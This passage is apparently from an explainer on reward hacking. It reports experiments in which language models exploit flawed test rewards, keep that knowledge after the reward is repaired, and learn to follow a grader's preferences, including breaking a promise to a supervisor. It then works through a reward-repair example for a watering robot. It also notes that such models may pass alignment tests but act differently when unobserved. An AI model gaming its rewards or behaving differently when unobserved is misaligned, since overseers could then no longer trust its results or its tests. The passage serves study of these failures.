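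At about step 180, when 40% of answers were exploits, Beigi and colleagues copied the model and continued training the copies under different rewards. In each of three copies, they closed two of the three flaws, and the model shifted to the one left open. After 60 more steps, exploits of that flaw made up 61%, 54% and 49% of answers in the three copies, compared with 40% for all three flaws combined before the split. Closing two flaws had lowered the reward for many exploits, but the best remaining exploit still earned more than honest work.

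In another copy, the researchers replaced the flawed reward with the complete tests. The exploit rate fell from 40% to 6% within 20 steps and later to 3%, and nearly half of the answers again passed both sets of tests. This is strong evidence that correcting the reward changes behaviour. But when they asked the model about the known exploits, it still gave clear answers to all three questions in about 73% of cases, almost as often as before.

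When the flawed reward was restored after 80 steps of correct grading, exploits became frequent again within 22 steps, compared with 164 in the original training. The correct reward had stopped the model from using the exploits without making it forget them. But the repaired model had also had about 260 steps of programming practice, which weakens the comparison. Training a model for equally long on correct grading alone, then switching it to the flawed reward, would show how much of the speed came from remembered exploits.

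Random rewards reduced the model's ability to explain the exploits, from 74% towards 15% of cases, but they cannot teach a model to program. Weakening the activation patterns linked to the ability to explain exploits lowered the exploit rate by 26 percentage points and hardly affected programming accuracy, though more answers failed the tests.

Lu and colleagues found a similar limit when they repaired environments only after a model had learned to exploit them. The model was exploiting 88% of its training tasks, and the repairs brought that rate to zero within two steps. On unseen tasks without repairs, however, it still used exploits in 86% of attempts. A late repair therefore protects only the tasks it covers, so a designer who repairs some environments should not send the model back to unrepaired ones.

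### A model that follows its grader

Besides particular exploits, a model may learn a general strategy of working out what its grader rewards and providing it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) looked for this tendency in versions of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 saved at different points of a reinforcement-learning run that aimed at capability and included no safety training.

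The researchers made two copies of each version and trained them further on invented documents. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded completing the task and OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. Both copies then faced a programming task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

| | Grader rewards completing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
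|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier version | 40% broke the promise | 24% broke the promise | 16 points |
| Later version | 87% broke the promise | 9% broke the promise | 78 points |

The later version sided with the grader far more consistently, whichever preference the documents attributed to the grader. Across 14 programming evaluations, siding with the grader also tended to increase during training, more strongly in some than in others. Højmark and colleagues also tested another model, gpt-oss-120b, and found that the grader's supposed preferences had an average effect of 33 percentage points, compared with 86 points in copies trained to exploit tests.

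Such a tendency limits what repairing the reward can do. If a model that has the goal of helping and a model that has the goal of pleasing the grader behave identically on every training task, they earn the same return under any reward for those tasks, so no correction, penalty or potential can favour one over the other. After a repair, the second model would follow the new grader, including any remaining errors. Højmark and colleagues add that such a model may do well in alignment tests and behave differently where it predicts there is no grader.

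### A repair worked through

A designer can first locate the exploit, then rewrite the guidance bonuses as potentials, repair the task reward separately, and check that repair for new reward cycles.

Suppose a robot has to water eight potted plants in a shift of 60 steps. It earns 10 points for each pot whose surface sensor reads wet at the end of the shift. To guide it, the designer adds 2 points each time it fills its watering can. Soaking a pot down to the roots takes a full can, and the robot has time to soak only four pots. It could instead sprinkle all eight from a single can, or fill and empty the can 30 times. Without discounting, soaking earns 48 points, sprinkling earns 82, and repeatedly refilling the can earns 60.

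To find the source of each exploit, the designer imagines the task without the bonus. Standing at the tap would then earn nothing, so that exploit comes from the bonus. Sprinkling would still earn 80 points. The sensors work correctly, so this exploit comes from the task reward, which gives points for wet surfaces when the plants need wet roots.

The designer first replaces the bonus with a potential of 2 points for every canful of water in the can or the pots. The potential is zero at the start, when everything is dry, and returns to zero when the shift ends. Filling the can earns 2 points, emptying it down the drain loses them, and pouring water into a pot changes nothing. This removes the exploit at the tap, but sprinkling still earns 80 points while soaking earns 40.

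Next, the designer changes the task reward by putting moisture probes at root level and giving 10 points each time a pot's roots go from dry to moist. Soaking four pots still earns 40 points, but sprinkling now earns nothing.

The last step is to look for sequences of actions that return to their starting point with a net gain in points. One pot stands beside the tap. The robot can fill its can and soak this pot in 6 steps, then tip the pot and drain it in 2. This restores the starting state and leaves the robot with 10 more points. It can soak the pot seven times in a shift and earn 70 points, more than for watering four plants. Such cycles are sometimes intended, as with the night watchman's rounds, but here the repeated soaking doesn't help the plants. The designer therefore gives points only for pots whose roots are moist at the end of the shift.

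| | Original rewards | Potential instead of bonus | Pay for each soaking | Pay for moist roots at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soak four pots | 48 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Sprinkle eight pots | 82 | 80 | 0 | 0 |
| Fill and empty the can | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Soak and drain one pot | 24 | 10 | 70 | 10 |

The designer changed the task reward twice and did not have to revise the potential, because the theorem holds for any task reward. With the original bonus for filling the can, the designer would have had to recheck the bonus after each change.

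The table contains only behaviours that somebody thought of. The designer should therefore train the robot again after each repair, watch what it does, and compare its reward with a measure not used in training. For instance, a gardener could dig into a few pots at the end of the shift to see whether the roots are wet.
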